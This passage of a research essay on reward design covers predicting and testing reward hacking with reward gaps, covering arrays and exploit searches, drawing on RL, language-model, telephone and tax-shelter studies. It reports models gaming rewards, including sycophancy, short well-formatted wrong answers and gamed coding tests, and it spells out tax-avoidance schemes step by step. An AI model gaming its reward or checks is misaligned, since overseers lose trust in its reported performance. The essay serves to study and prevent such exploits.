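The first average covers attempts that show the behavior, and the second covers all the attempts it can replace. In another task, the robot had to stack one cube and not a similar one. It chose a cube by position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one, and the second average had to cover successful attempts. In one arrangement, stacking the wrong cube scored 0.67 and stacking the right one scored 0.55. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

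This rule correctly predicted the direction in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. When they repaired the reward by putting the other objects back in their original places before scoring the images, the calculation no longer predicted a problem, and wrong-object failures stopped increasing relative to training on true task completion. Eight of the nine studies used a single learned score, and the other combined Robometer's estimate of progress with a cost per step. The rule applies to the total reward, however many terms it contains.

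The procedure therefore also needs to flag unwanted behavior that earns more than the attempts it could replace. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and none for searching, searching earns 0.10, abstaining 0 and guessing −0.60. Abstaining earns less than searching, but training would still push an agent that mostly guesses at first strongly toward abstaining. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues found that the +1, 0, −1 reward often led models to abstain on everything.

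A similar calculation works for language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote prompts in which a user states a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

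OpenAI could have run such a test on each of GPT-4o's reward signals, and on their sum, before the April 2025 update. But averages are reliable mainly when training changes the model only slightly. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, rare replies with extremely high scores can reverse the prediction.

### Repairing the incentives in a simulated kitchen

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used reward gaps to repair a reward function, then trained agents on the repaired version. Their main test was Overcooked, a cooking game in which two simulated chefs work together. In the first kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass onions and dishes to the other, who cooks. Delivering a three-onion soup earns 20 points, and delivering anything else earns nothing. The game's built-in shaping adds 3 points for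 putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

The chefs can start cooking before the recipe is complete, and the 5-point bonus applies to any cooked soup. Urgun and Gungor trained chefs on this reward and watched 150 episodes. The chefs delivered 407 worthless soups, 386 of which contained only one onion.

To measure the incentive, Urgun and Gungor restart the game from a recorded state and run it for one step in two ways. In one run, a chef acts, for example by picking up the soup, while the other chef stays still. In the other run, both stay still. The signed reward gap is

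g = σ · [r(act) − r(stay)]

where r is the acting chef's training reward and σ is +1 for an event that helps the task, such as collecting a soup that sells, or −1 for one that doesn't. A positive g means that the reward agrees with the task, and a negative g means that it opposes it. Picking up a worthless soup earned 5 more than staying still, so its signed gap was −5. Starting an incomplete recipe made no difference to the reward, so nothing discouraged it.

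If the chefs earned every bonus along the way, a worthless one-onion soup brought them 11 points in total, while a proper three-onion soup brought 17 plus 20 for the delivery. The proper soup also earned more points per onion. But a beginner seldom completes one, so the relevant comparison was between making the worthless soup and doing nothing, as Luo and colleagues' rule would suggest.

Urgun and Gungor gave the measurements to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which could read the game's code, revise the reward and run short training tests. The table shows the main versions of the reward, each from one training run. The two middle columns give the reward for an unwanted event minus the reward for staying still, so a negative number means the reward discourages the event.

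| Reward | Starting a bad recipe | Picking up a worthless soup | Points per episode | Worthless deliveries per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for both events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for adding ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Shared credit, pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| As above, plus credit for the supplier | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

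The first repair removed both bad incentives, but the chefs then delivered nothing. Performance improved only when the reward also gave the chef who supplies the onions a share of the credit for their use and included a small penalty for picking up a dish too early. That version still gave a reward of 0.01 for picking up a worthless soup. Correcting the sign barely changed the score, so the size of a gap matters as well as its sign.

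A separate test confirmed that shared credit mattered. Urgun and Gungor kept the final reward's total the same but gave all the credit for adding an ingredient to the chef who put it in the pot. Useful additions fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the average score fell to 0.4.

They then retrained chefs on the final reward with five new random seeds, which set the chance events in training. These runs averaged 87.2 points, with a standard deviation of 27.4. The same language model had also revised the reward with the same tools and budget but without the measurements, and chefs trained on that version averaged 37.3 points, with a standard deviation of 36.2. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages runs from 5.9 to 93.9 points.

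These results favor the measurements, but several details weaken the case. Each search ran only once, so the five seeds capture variation from training but not from the search. The built-in bonuses, split equally between the chefs, averaged 65.6 points, and the confidence interval for the improvement over that reward includes zero. On another five seeds, used for the test of shared credit, the final reward averaged only about 68. With twice as much training, it reached 168.0, compared with 101.9 for the reward designed without measurements, but the confidence interval for that difference also includes zero, though barely.

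In a second kitchen, where each chef had a full set of supplies, the difference was much smaller. The score was 380.4 points with the measurements (standard deviation 37.6) and 372.1 without them (standard deviation 33.2). Even without the measurements, the language model had found the recipe problem and added terms to fix it. A calculator helps most when the designer, human or machine, would otherwise miss the fault.

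### What the calculation misses

A calculator can score only the behaviors that somebody lists. Urgun and Gungor knew to test worthless soups, and Luo and colleagues decided in advance to count wrong drawers. A developer who listed "leave the vase on the belt" and "save the vase" would probably not have thought of saving the vase, collecting the points and putting it back on the belt. Finding such behavior requires a search, because even a longer list is limited to what people can imagine.

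A one-step gap also leaves out what happens after that step. For the circling bicycle, a one-step test would rate moving closer to the goal as good and moving away as neutral, and neither result shows that a full lap earns net reward. The test can also raise false alarms. If a potential-based bonus gives 5 points for picking up any soup and takes them back at delivery, picking up a worthless soup would show a gap of +5, although the bonus adds nothing by the end.

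Scoring whole trajectories solves both problems if the developer knows how each trajectory continues. This is harder to know when the continuation depends on what the agents learn. In Urgun and Gungor's test, the second chef stays still for only one step, so they can't tell from the gap that this chef will stop supplying onions after thousands of unrewarded attempts. They treat each bad gap as a reason to investigate and use training runs to decide whether a repair works.

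## Choosing which combinations of terms to test

Calculations can find some faults in a reward, but only training shows what an agent learns from it. A reward with ten optional terms has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on-off settings, and each may need its own training run. The ten terms also form 45 pairs, any of which could interact badly.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with only 0.8 billion parameters, and each full run cost $120 to $140 in rented computing. At that price, training all 1,024 settings with three random seeds each would cost about $400,000. Exhaustive search is realistic only when runs cost almost nothing, as in *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), which compared 312,130 reward functions in each of two small simulated environments, running each function 300 times.

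Developers need several seeds because identical settings can give very different results, as happened in the length-penalty sweep. The agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained varied less, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 2 percentage points. Even so, an interaction calculated from four settings with three seeds each would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so an interaction below 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

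### Adding terms, removing them and covering every pair

The table compares designs for ten optional terms, before any repeats.

| Design | Settings to train | Pairs tried together | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one term at a time | 11 | 0 of 45 | Never combines two added terms |
| Remove one term at a time | 11 | 45 of 45 | Seven or eight other terms are always present |
| Try every pair separately | 56 | 45 of 45 | Misses faults that need three terms |
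| Covering array | 6 | 45 of 45 | Identifies a bad run, not a bad pair |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 45 of 45 | Cost |

Adding one term at a time fails on the question-answering example, because the wrong-answer penalty and the search cost each pass when tested alone.

Removing one term at a time works well if the full reward contains a single bad pair, because removing either term clears the fault. If it contains two separate bad pairs, removing any one term leaves at least one pair in place, so every run fails. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) tested a tool-using agent this way, with five reward terms. Removing the term for the quality of tool-call arguments lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on another, so whether a term appears to help can also depend on the benchmark.

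A full factorial design trains an agent on every on-off combination of the terms. A covering array is a much smaller set of runs in which every pair of terms still appears in all four on-off combinations. For three terms, four runs are enough, and there are two ways to choose them. Suppose the question-answering agent's objective can include a third term, a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining. The table shows both arrays and omits guessing because it never has the highest return.

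| Array | Terms switched on | Return for searching | Return for abstaining | Best-paid behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.55 | 0 | Search |
| A | Wrong-answer penalty, search cost | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |
| A | Wrong-answer penalty, abstention penalty | 0.10 | −0.20 | Search |
| A | Search cost, abstention penalty | 0.35 | −0.20 | Search |
| B | Wrong-answer penalty | 0.10 | 0 | Search |
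| B | Search cost | 0.35 | 0 | Search |
| B | Abstention penalty | 0.55 | −0.20 | Search |
| B | All three | −0.10 | −0.20 | Search |

Array A reveals the fault but doesn't show which combination causes it. The failing run is the only one with both the wrong-answer penalty and the search cost, the only one with the wrong-answer penalty but no abstention penalty, and the only one with the search cost but no abstention penalty. Any of these three pairings could explain the failure.

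Array B misses the fault because its only run with both the wrong-answer penalty and the search cost also includes the abstention penalty. That third term masks the fault by making abstaining even worse than searching at a loss, and the fault would return if a developer later dropped the term.

Masking also occurs in practice. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) trained a model to skip unneeded reasoning steps. When the model was rewarded for correctness and for the share of steps skipped, its accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 88% to 51%. Adding a penalty on the number of skips brought accuracy back to 85%. A developer who trained only on the complete reward would not have learned how harmful the skipping reward was without that penalty. In *PiCA* (2026), a search agent rewarded for answer quality and penalized for each search collapsed after step 100, and adding a third reward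 prevented the collapse.

### Six runs for ten terms

An array for ten terms can be built by leaving every term off in run 1 and switching each term on in a different set of three of the other five runs. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each term.

| Run | Terms switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
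| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Two terms that are each on in three of five runs must share at least one run. Because their sets of runs differ, each term is also on in a run where the other is off, and both are off in run 1.

Suppose A is the wrong-answer penalty and J is the search cost, and they appear together only in run 4. If only that run fails, the other five runs rule out most explanations but leave 15 that involve two terms. In three of these, a pair does harm together (A and J, D and H, or E and G). In the other 12, one term does harm because another is missing. Removing the six terms from run 4 one at a time would usually identify the cause, but would take six more runs.

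If D is the abstention penalty, run 4 passes and the array misses the fault. Shuffling the letters among the terms and training the runs in a second array reduces this risk. A larger array of 12 runs can include every on-off combination of any three of the ten terms. At least one of those runs would have the wrong-answer penalty and the search cost but not the abstention penalty, although another term might still mask the fault.

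### How many factors cause a software failure?

Software testers use covering arrays because most failures seem to need only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to be true at once to cause each failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, that failure takes two conditions.

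One study analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. For a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

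NIST, the US standards institute, calls this pattern the interaction rule, and its *Our Research Program* reports that the limit of six has held across thousands of failure reports. But testing pairs alone is often not enough. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise testing could find between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study.

These studies count only failures that somebody noticed, and a failure that needs eight conditions is less likely to occur during testing than one that needs fewer. Kuhn and colleagues expected products already in use to have harder-to-trigger faults than systems still in development, but found the opposite.

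The bigger difficulty in applying the rule to rewards is that small deductions add up. Suppose searching returns 0.55, abstaining returns 0, and each of ten penalties takes 0.06 from searching. Any nine penalties leave searching at 0.01, but all ten reduce it to −0.05, so the agent abstains only when all ten are present. The six-run array would miss this fault because no run contains more than six terms. Developers should therefore always train on the complete reward as well, which adds only one setting.

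### Telephone services that misbehaved together

Telephone engineers had a similar problem when they added services to ordinary calls. Services that worked on their own sometimes malfunctioned when combined, which engineers call the feature interaction problem. For example, call waiting plays a tone to someone already on the phone, while forwarding on busy sends the new call to another number. A busy line triggers both services, but only one can handle the call.

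In another standard example, Ann blocks her phone from calling a certain number. She then calls Bob, who forwards his calls to that number, and the call goes through. The blocking service checked the number Ann dialed and the forwarding service redirected the call as Bob had set it to, so each worked as designed.

Researchers developed ways to find such pairs automatically. They describe the basic telephone call and each service as a state machine, which lists the states a call can be in and the events that move it between them. They also write down what each service guarantees, such as "this phone never connects to a blocked number". A program called a model checker explores every state a pair of services can reach. If a guarantee holds with one service but fails when the second is added, the checker reports the pair and the events that led to the failure. To save time, simpler programs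 first select pairs that respond to the same event or change the same data.

Engineers can search this way because they wrote the rules that determine how the services behave. A developer can analyze reward code in the same way, but the agent's policy doesn't exist until after training. Someone also has to write the guarantees. Without a rule about blocked numbers, the checker would not flag Ann's call.

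### Weights are not switches

A term's weight can take any value, so the term is not simply on or off. For continuous inputs, Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing the range into classes within which the software should behave the same way, then testing one value from each. Dividing the range this way is difficult for reward weights because the break-even point for one weight depends on the others.

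A calculation can avoid this problem for any unwanted behavior that the developer has listed. In a weighted sum, each weight affects only its own part of the reward gap. The developer can therefore find the worst combination by setting each weight separately to whichever end of its range most favors the unwanted behavior. With a wrong-answer penalty p of up to 1, a search cost c of up to 0.05 and an abstention penalty a of up to 0.2, the gap between searching and abstaining is

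0.55 − 0.45p − 4c + a

The lowest value is −0.10, at p = 1, c = 0.05 and a = 0. The calculation finds the fault, and the abstention penalty can't mask it because that penalty is set to zero. With ten terms, the calculation takes ten simple choices instead of 1,024 comparisons. It doesn't predict what happens when the training algorithm rescales the rewards or when the agent finds an unlisted behavior.

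Training runs are still necessary to check such effects, and testing more weights makes the arrays larger. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) shows an array that covers every pair of values for three factors with three values each in nine tests, instead of the 27 needed to test all combinations. With ten values for each factor, covering every pair takes at least 100 tests.

Testing only two values per weight can mislead. In work on video reasoning, Li and colleagues tried four ratios of the length weight to the task weight. The model located the right moment in a video 42.1% of the time at a ratio of 0, 42.9% at 0.5, 40.6% at 1 and 37.8% at 2. A developer who compared only 0 and 0.5 would conclude that the length reward was harmless. The run at a ratio of 1 also gave formatting more weight relative to the task, so the sweep doesn't completely isolate the length weight. The researchers didn't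 have the computing budget for a wider sweep.

Raising a weight can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Search-G1* (2026) raised the penalty per search from 0.02 to 0.05, and the trained agent searched more. If training always found the best policy for the weighted sum, a higher penalty could never increase the average number of searches, so the increase must come from the training process or from chance.

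### Putting a number on an interaction

With three terms, the interaction between two of them can depend on the third. In the question-answering example, the share of correct answers measures performance. Without the abstention penalty, the interaction between the wrong-answer penalty and the search cost is −0.55, as before. With the abstention penalty, all four settings score 0.55, so the interaction is 0. A factorial contrast averages the two interactions and gives −0.275, which describes neither case. Developers who have trained all eight settings should also look at the two separate values.

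A Sobol index expresses an interaction as a share of the total variation in performance. If each term is equally likely to be on or off, the index for terms i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢⱼ / 4)² / Var(U)

Here Iᵢⱼ is the average interaction and Var(U) is the variance of performance across all settings. Seven of the eight settings score 0.55 and one scores 0, so the variance is 0.0331 and the index is (−0.275 / 4)² / 0.0331 = 0.14. The interaction between the wrong-answer penalty and the search cost accounts for about a seventh of the variation. Squaring removes the sign, so the index doesn't show whether the interaction does harm.

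A Shapley interaction index keeps the interaction's sign. Like a factorial contrast, it averages the interaction over the settings of the other terms, but it gives the same total weight to each possible number of other terms that are on. With ten terms, it therefore gives more weight than a factorial contrast does to settings where almost all or almost none of the others are on. In this example, the index is again −0.275.

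With ten terms, developers need at least 56 settings to estimate the baseline, each term's separate effect and all 45 pair interactions. A standard balanced design uses 128. Every run in a balanced design contributes to every estimate, so developers can often run each setting once, with a different seed, instead of repeating it several times.

### What language-model studies have varied together

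Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary several reward terms of a language model jointly, and no published study appears to have used a covering array to do so. Most change terms one at a time or in a fixed order. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) separately varied the weight on formatting and the weight on retrieving useful documents. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) added a style penalty and then a reward for following a plan. Each addition improved results on all four starting models, but the study didn't test the plan reward without the style penalty, so it can't measure how the two interact.

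Other studies add two terms at once. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent rewarded for partly matching the reference answer learned to stop answering. They added a 0.1 penalty for not searching and another for not answering, which raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 39.1% to 42.9%. The answering penalty probably accounts for most of the gain, since refusing to answer was the main fault, but this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Jayadas and colleagues used a similar reward without either penalty on their smaller model, and it didn't stop answering in any of three runs, so a combination that passes on one model may fail on another.

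*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) trained with all four combinations of two weights, each set to either 0.1 or 0.3. One weight was on a reward for confident right answers, and the other was on a penalty for confident wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on grade-school math.

| Model | Both 0.1 | Only the penalty at 0.3 | Only the reward at 0.3 | Both 0.3 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
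| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.3% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 88.0% | +1.1 points |

The interactions are small and have opposite signs, so they could easily be noise. One setting for each model falls below its baseline (86.3% and 87.6%), although the paper concludes that the method is robust because all four settings match or exceed the baselines.

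Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, used a larger design. They trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, with rewards for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the text. They combined six versions of the reward with two starting points and two ways of generating the output, for 48 configurations across the two models. They varied the weights and the penalty for invalid diagrams, but removed the penalty only when the weights were equal, so the design can't show how the penalty interacts with the weights.

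Two of the six versions were mathematically identical but used separate code, so the difference between their results is a useful measure of noise. For Llama without earlier training on diagrams, one produced 39 valid diagrams out of 105 and the other 88. Removing the penalty from the second version changed its total by only 12. Rombach and colleagues tested for statistical significance across the 105 descriptions, but that doesn't account for differences between training runs. Their evidence about the penalty is stronger for Qwen. Removing it lowered the syntax score by 0.14 from one starting point and 0.09 from the other, while the identical versions differed by at most 0.02.

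Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adding up sensible rewards can be enough to cause reward hacking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems, giving equal weight to correctness, format and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% at the end. A correct answer that met the format and length requirements would still have earned 3 points, while a wrong one that met them earned 2, so a break-even calculation would not have predicted the reward hacking.

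The same sum raised another model's accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, so the harm depended on the model. The main experiments compare ways of weighting the three rewards without removing any, so the length reward alone could have caused the first model's drop in accuracy. Training that model in four settings, with the format and length rewards each on or off, would show whether the combination caused the drop.

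## Searching for the behavior that exploits a combination

Training agents on many combinations of terms, even on a well-chosen covering array, reveals only the behavior that those agents happen to learn. An agent may behave well because during training it never tried an unwanted behavior that would have earned more reward.

Developers can search for such behavior directly. The search looks for an attempt that earns a high reward while a separate measure of intended performance stays low. If R(τ) is the return for an attempt τ, U(τ) is its intended performance and u is the lowest acceptable performance, then

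Exploit gap = (highest R(τ) with U(τ) < u) − (highest R(τ) with U(τ) ≥ u)

A positive gap means that some unacceptable attempt earns more than every acceptable one. In the conveyor-belt example, with a penalty weight of 1, leaving the vase safe returns 35 and putting it back so that it breaks returns 47, a gap of 12 between those two behaviors. A program that tries sequences of actions could find the second behavior without anyone listing it first.

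### A shelter made of lawful steps

Tax authorities face the same problem with tax shelters, which are sequences of apparently lawful steps that together reduce tax in a way lawmakers did not intend. An analyst can find a benefit cliff by varying one household's earnings, but a shelter doesn't exist until someone works out which entities to create and what they should sell to each other.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, work through a scheme called iBOB. It depends on an asset's basis, which is roughly what the owner paid for it. The taxable gain on a sale is the price minus the basis. Mr. Jones owns most of a hotel through two partnerships, JonesCo and NewCo. His share is worth $198 and has a basis of $119, so selling the hotel would produce a taxable gain of $79. He avoids it in three steps:

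1. FamilyTrust, which Jones controls, buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a promissory note for $198.
2. FamilyTrust uses an option in the tax code to raise its basis in the hotel to $198.
3. NewCo sells the hotel to an outsider for $200, and Jones has no taxable gain.

JonesCo owes tax on the note only when payments arrive, and FamilyTrust never intends to make any.

Raising the basis protects genuine buyers from tax on gains that arose before they bought, and taxing a note as payments arrive keeps sellers from owing tax before they have the money to pay it. The scheme needs both rules, which makes it a bad combination in the strict sense. Without the first rule, the hotel sale would produce the $79 gain, and without the second, JonesCo would have a similar gain as soon as it sold its share, assuming its basis in the share was also about $119. Once someone notices such a scheme, courts can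 disallow it because its steps have no business purpose.

### Evolving schemes and audits together

MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, hosted a project to find these schemes automatically. The program, STEALTH, encodes simplified partnership tax rules and tracks who owns what among two taxpayers and three partnerships. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random lists of transactions, keeps those that score well, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. A scheme's score is

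Deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

The audit score represents the likelihood of an audit and is the sum of points for suspicious events, such as exchanging property for a promissory note. A second population, made up of audit score sheets, evolves at the same time to detect the most profitable schemes.

Hemberg and colleagues' setup allows 2,500 transactions and therefore about 6 million sequences of two, although many are impossible. Each run evolved 100 schemes over 100 generations, so it tried at most about 10,000. When no audit point could detect iBOB, the search found it in 34 of 100 runs. Many of the other runs settled on schemes that the auditors easily caught. When an audit point could detect iBOB, the scheme did not spread. When at least one kind of event always went unaudited, the schemes and audits kept adapting to each other, with new schemes spreading quickly and audits catching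 up more slowly.

The researchers then lengthened the chain of partnerships and used 500 schemes per generation. The search found a variant in which FamilyTrust buys into the partnership that directly owns the hotel. A similar-looking purchase further up the chain saves no tax, and the search never produced one.

STEALTH outputs a readable list of transactions, from which a tax lawyer could work out which rules are responsible. The program doesn't identify the rules itself, though its audit points show which kinds of events accompany large losses. The researchers chose the entities, assets and transactions with iBOB in mind, so the result shows the search can rediscover a known scheme when given the right components.

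### Counting the rules behind the best plans

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) goes further toward identifying the rules. It codes laws on forming companies, licensing patents and deducting expenses. A program then searches for ways to organize a company that owns a technology patent and sells in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. The program can add subsidiaries, license or transfer the patent, and use Bermuda as a tax haven. The search favors profitable structures but also samples ordinary ones for comparison.

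The researchers kept only the plans that earned revenue in all four countries, so that every plan represented the same business, and sorted them by profit after tax. The profits fell in sharp steps that divided the plans into groups with different tax structures. They would have been nearly equal if the law treated equivalent businesses alike. The researchers then counted how often each legal provision reduced the tax bill in each group. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that concern low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. These provisions are part of a well-known arrangement called the Dutch sandwich.

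Counting how often each provision appears in the best plans can mislead, because a harmless deduction that every company claims will also appear in them. Removing one provision at a time and repeating the search would show which ones the scheme depends on. The researchers had also selected laws relevant to a known scheme, as Hemberg and colleagues did.

The method should also work well for rewards. A developer could collect many attempts in which the agent performs the task equally well, sort them by total reward, and see which terms separate the highest-scoring attempts from the rest. This would find terms that distort behavior even when the agent completes the task.

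### Asking a language model for the scheme

Coding the law by hand is slow, and US tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. *Shelter Check*, a 2022 article, proposed using AI to find tax-minimization strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could block them first. It warned that large accounting or law firms might develop the technology earlier and use it quietly. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) recall predicting that such an AI would need only the text of the law, without hand-coded rules.

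*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) uses 36 known tax strategies for its main test, each of which took a tax expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. The researchers gave a model the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete plan. An expert judged that 11 of 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Both models date from 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

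One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. A taxpayer holds most of an investment fund, which makes two opposite bets so one gains what the other loses. The fund sells the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. Other investors then add money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share. The fund sells the winning bet in the same tax year, which avoids a rule that Congress wrote against such pairs. Suppose each bet moves by $1 million and the taxpayer's share falls from 80% to 20%. The taxpayer reports $800,000 of losses and $200,000 of gains, a net deduction of $600,000, although the fund broke even.

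A correct legal analysis of a plan explains what each rule does, so this approach can in principle identify which rules are jointly responsible. But in this test, the researchers had already narrowed the law to the passages behind a known strategy. A search that started from the whole tax code would also have to find those passages.

### When the judge is wrong

A search also needs a reliable way to tell real exploits from plans that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy no longer worked, then asked models whether the altered strategy was at least arguable under the law. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. All three models rejected every plan when asked the stricter question of whether it was correct, but the researchers had rewritten the flawed steps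 until the models did so.

These errors would create a lot of work for reviewers. If 30 of 100 proposed plans work, and a judge accepts 29 of those plus a third of the other 70, an expert has to review about 52 plans, 23 of which don't work.

A search can make this worse by finding the cases that the judge gets wrong. *AI Finds A Way* describes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that cause a language model to give unsafe replies. A classifier scored the replies, but some of the highest-scoring prompts caused the classifier to label safe replies as unsafe, so the collection filled with prompts that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares replies with each other, which was harder to fool.

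In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train the judge and the search against each other, much as STEALTH does. A language model learns to score highly on a fixed reward model while evading an auditor. The auditor, a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activity as input, learns to recognize the exploitative responses. Developers then train an ordinary model on a reward that shrinks when the auditor flags a likely exploit. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

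| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward reduced by the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Most of the improvement came from retraining the reward model on the exploits, which suggests that finding exploits matters more than how developers then use them. The weak point is the auditor's training examples of exploits, which are responses that score unusually high and differ from human-preferred responses in the reward model's internal activity. This rule of thumb doesn't independently check whether a response is good.

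The auditor flags responses without explaining them. These experiments used a single learned reward model, so there were no separate terms to examine. If the reward were a sum of several terms, developers would have to rescore each flagged response, removing one term at a time, to find the cause.

### Predicting when a known exploit takes over

Developers who know that an exploit exists may still want to know how soon it will emerge and spread during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this with programming problems that each contained one of two deliberate loopholes. A model received the same reward for passing a weak check as for solving the problem. The study recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes (combinations of settings such as model size, learning rate and problem order) and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts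 used the loophole.

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each step, it draws a group of attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities by amounts learned from real training runs. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of onset times for hacking without training the model.

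The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset for eight new recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimates were off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs. The predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85, though eight recipes are few for judging a ranking.

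How often a model hacked before training did not determine the onset of hacking during training. Generating more attempts per problem could make it earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack that training can reinforce. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders from a set they had designed by hand to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Some of that delay may come from the hand designs rather than the simulator's selection, since they didn't report real runs of the other designs.

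SimHack cannot discover an exploit, because someone must first label hacks in real training runs. It identifies the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread, but it doesn't identify reward terms. The same approach might predict how changing a term's weight affects when hacking starts, but the tests varied only model size, problem order, attempts per problem and learning rate.

### A searched reward meets a new shortcut

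Developers can also search for the reward itself and keep whichever version trains the best agents. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether this protects against exploits. The agent moved through small grids of rooms with keys and doors. Besides the task reward, it had four "needs", for seeing new views, picking up objects, dropping them, and opening or closing doors. Each need h started at 0.5, and the matching event reduced it. The added reward at each step was the fall in

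V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

For each need, the search chose a weight, how much an event reduced the need, and how fast the need grew back. It compared 240 candidates over 1,560 training runs. On one of the tasks used in the search, agents trained with the selected reward averaged 84% success during training, compared with 29% for agents trained with the task reward alone.

Metoyer then added an action, absent from the search, that reset every need to zero at no cost. Using it on the first step earns

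0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

Because this is positive, Metoyer predicted before training that learning would collapse. With the reset, average success fell from 83% to 14%, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4.

Solving the task should still have earned the most. The needs give at most 0.64 in one attempt, and an agent that resets them just before finishing collects almost all of that plus the task reward. Comparing the best returns would therefore not have predicted the collapse. More likely, the agents lost guidance because an early reset uses up the rewards for picking up keys and opening doors. They weren't pressing the reset constantly. Late in training, they used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing randomly among their seven actions.

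By the formula, dropping objects contributes 0.24 of the reset's 0.64 reward, picking them up 0.16, new views 0.14 and doors 0.10. Metoyer didn't retrain agents with fewer needs, so the experiment doesn't show which of these terms the collapse depends on. The broader lesson, in Metoyer's words, is that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains".

### A flaw that earlier searches missed

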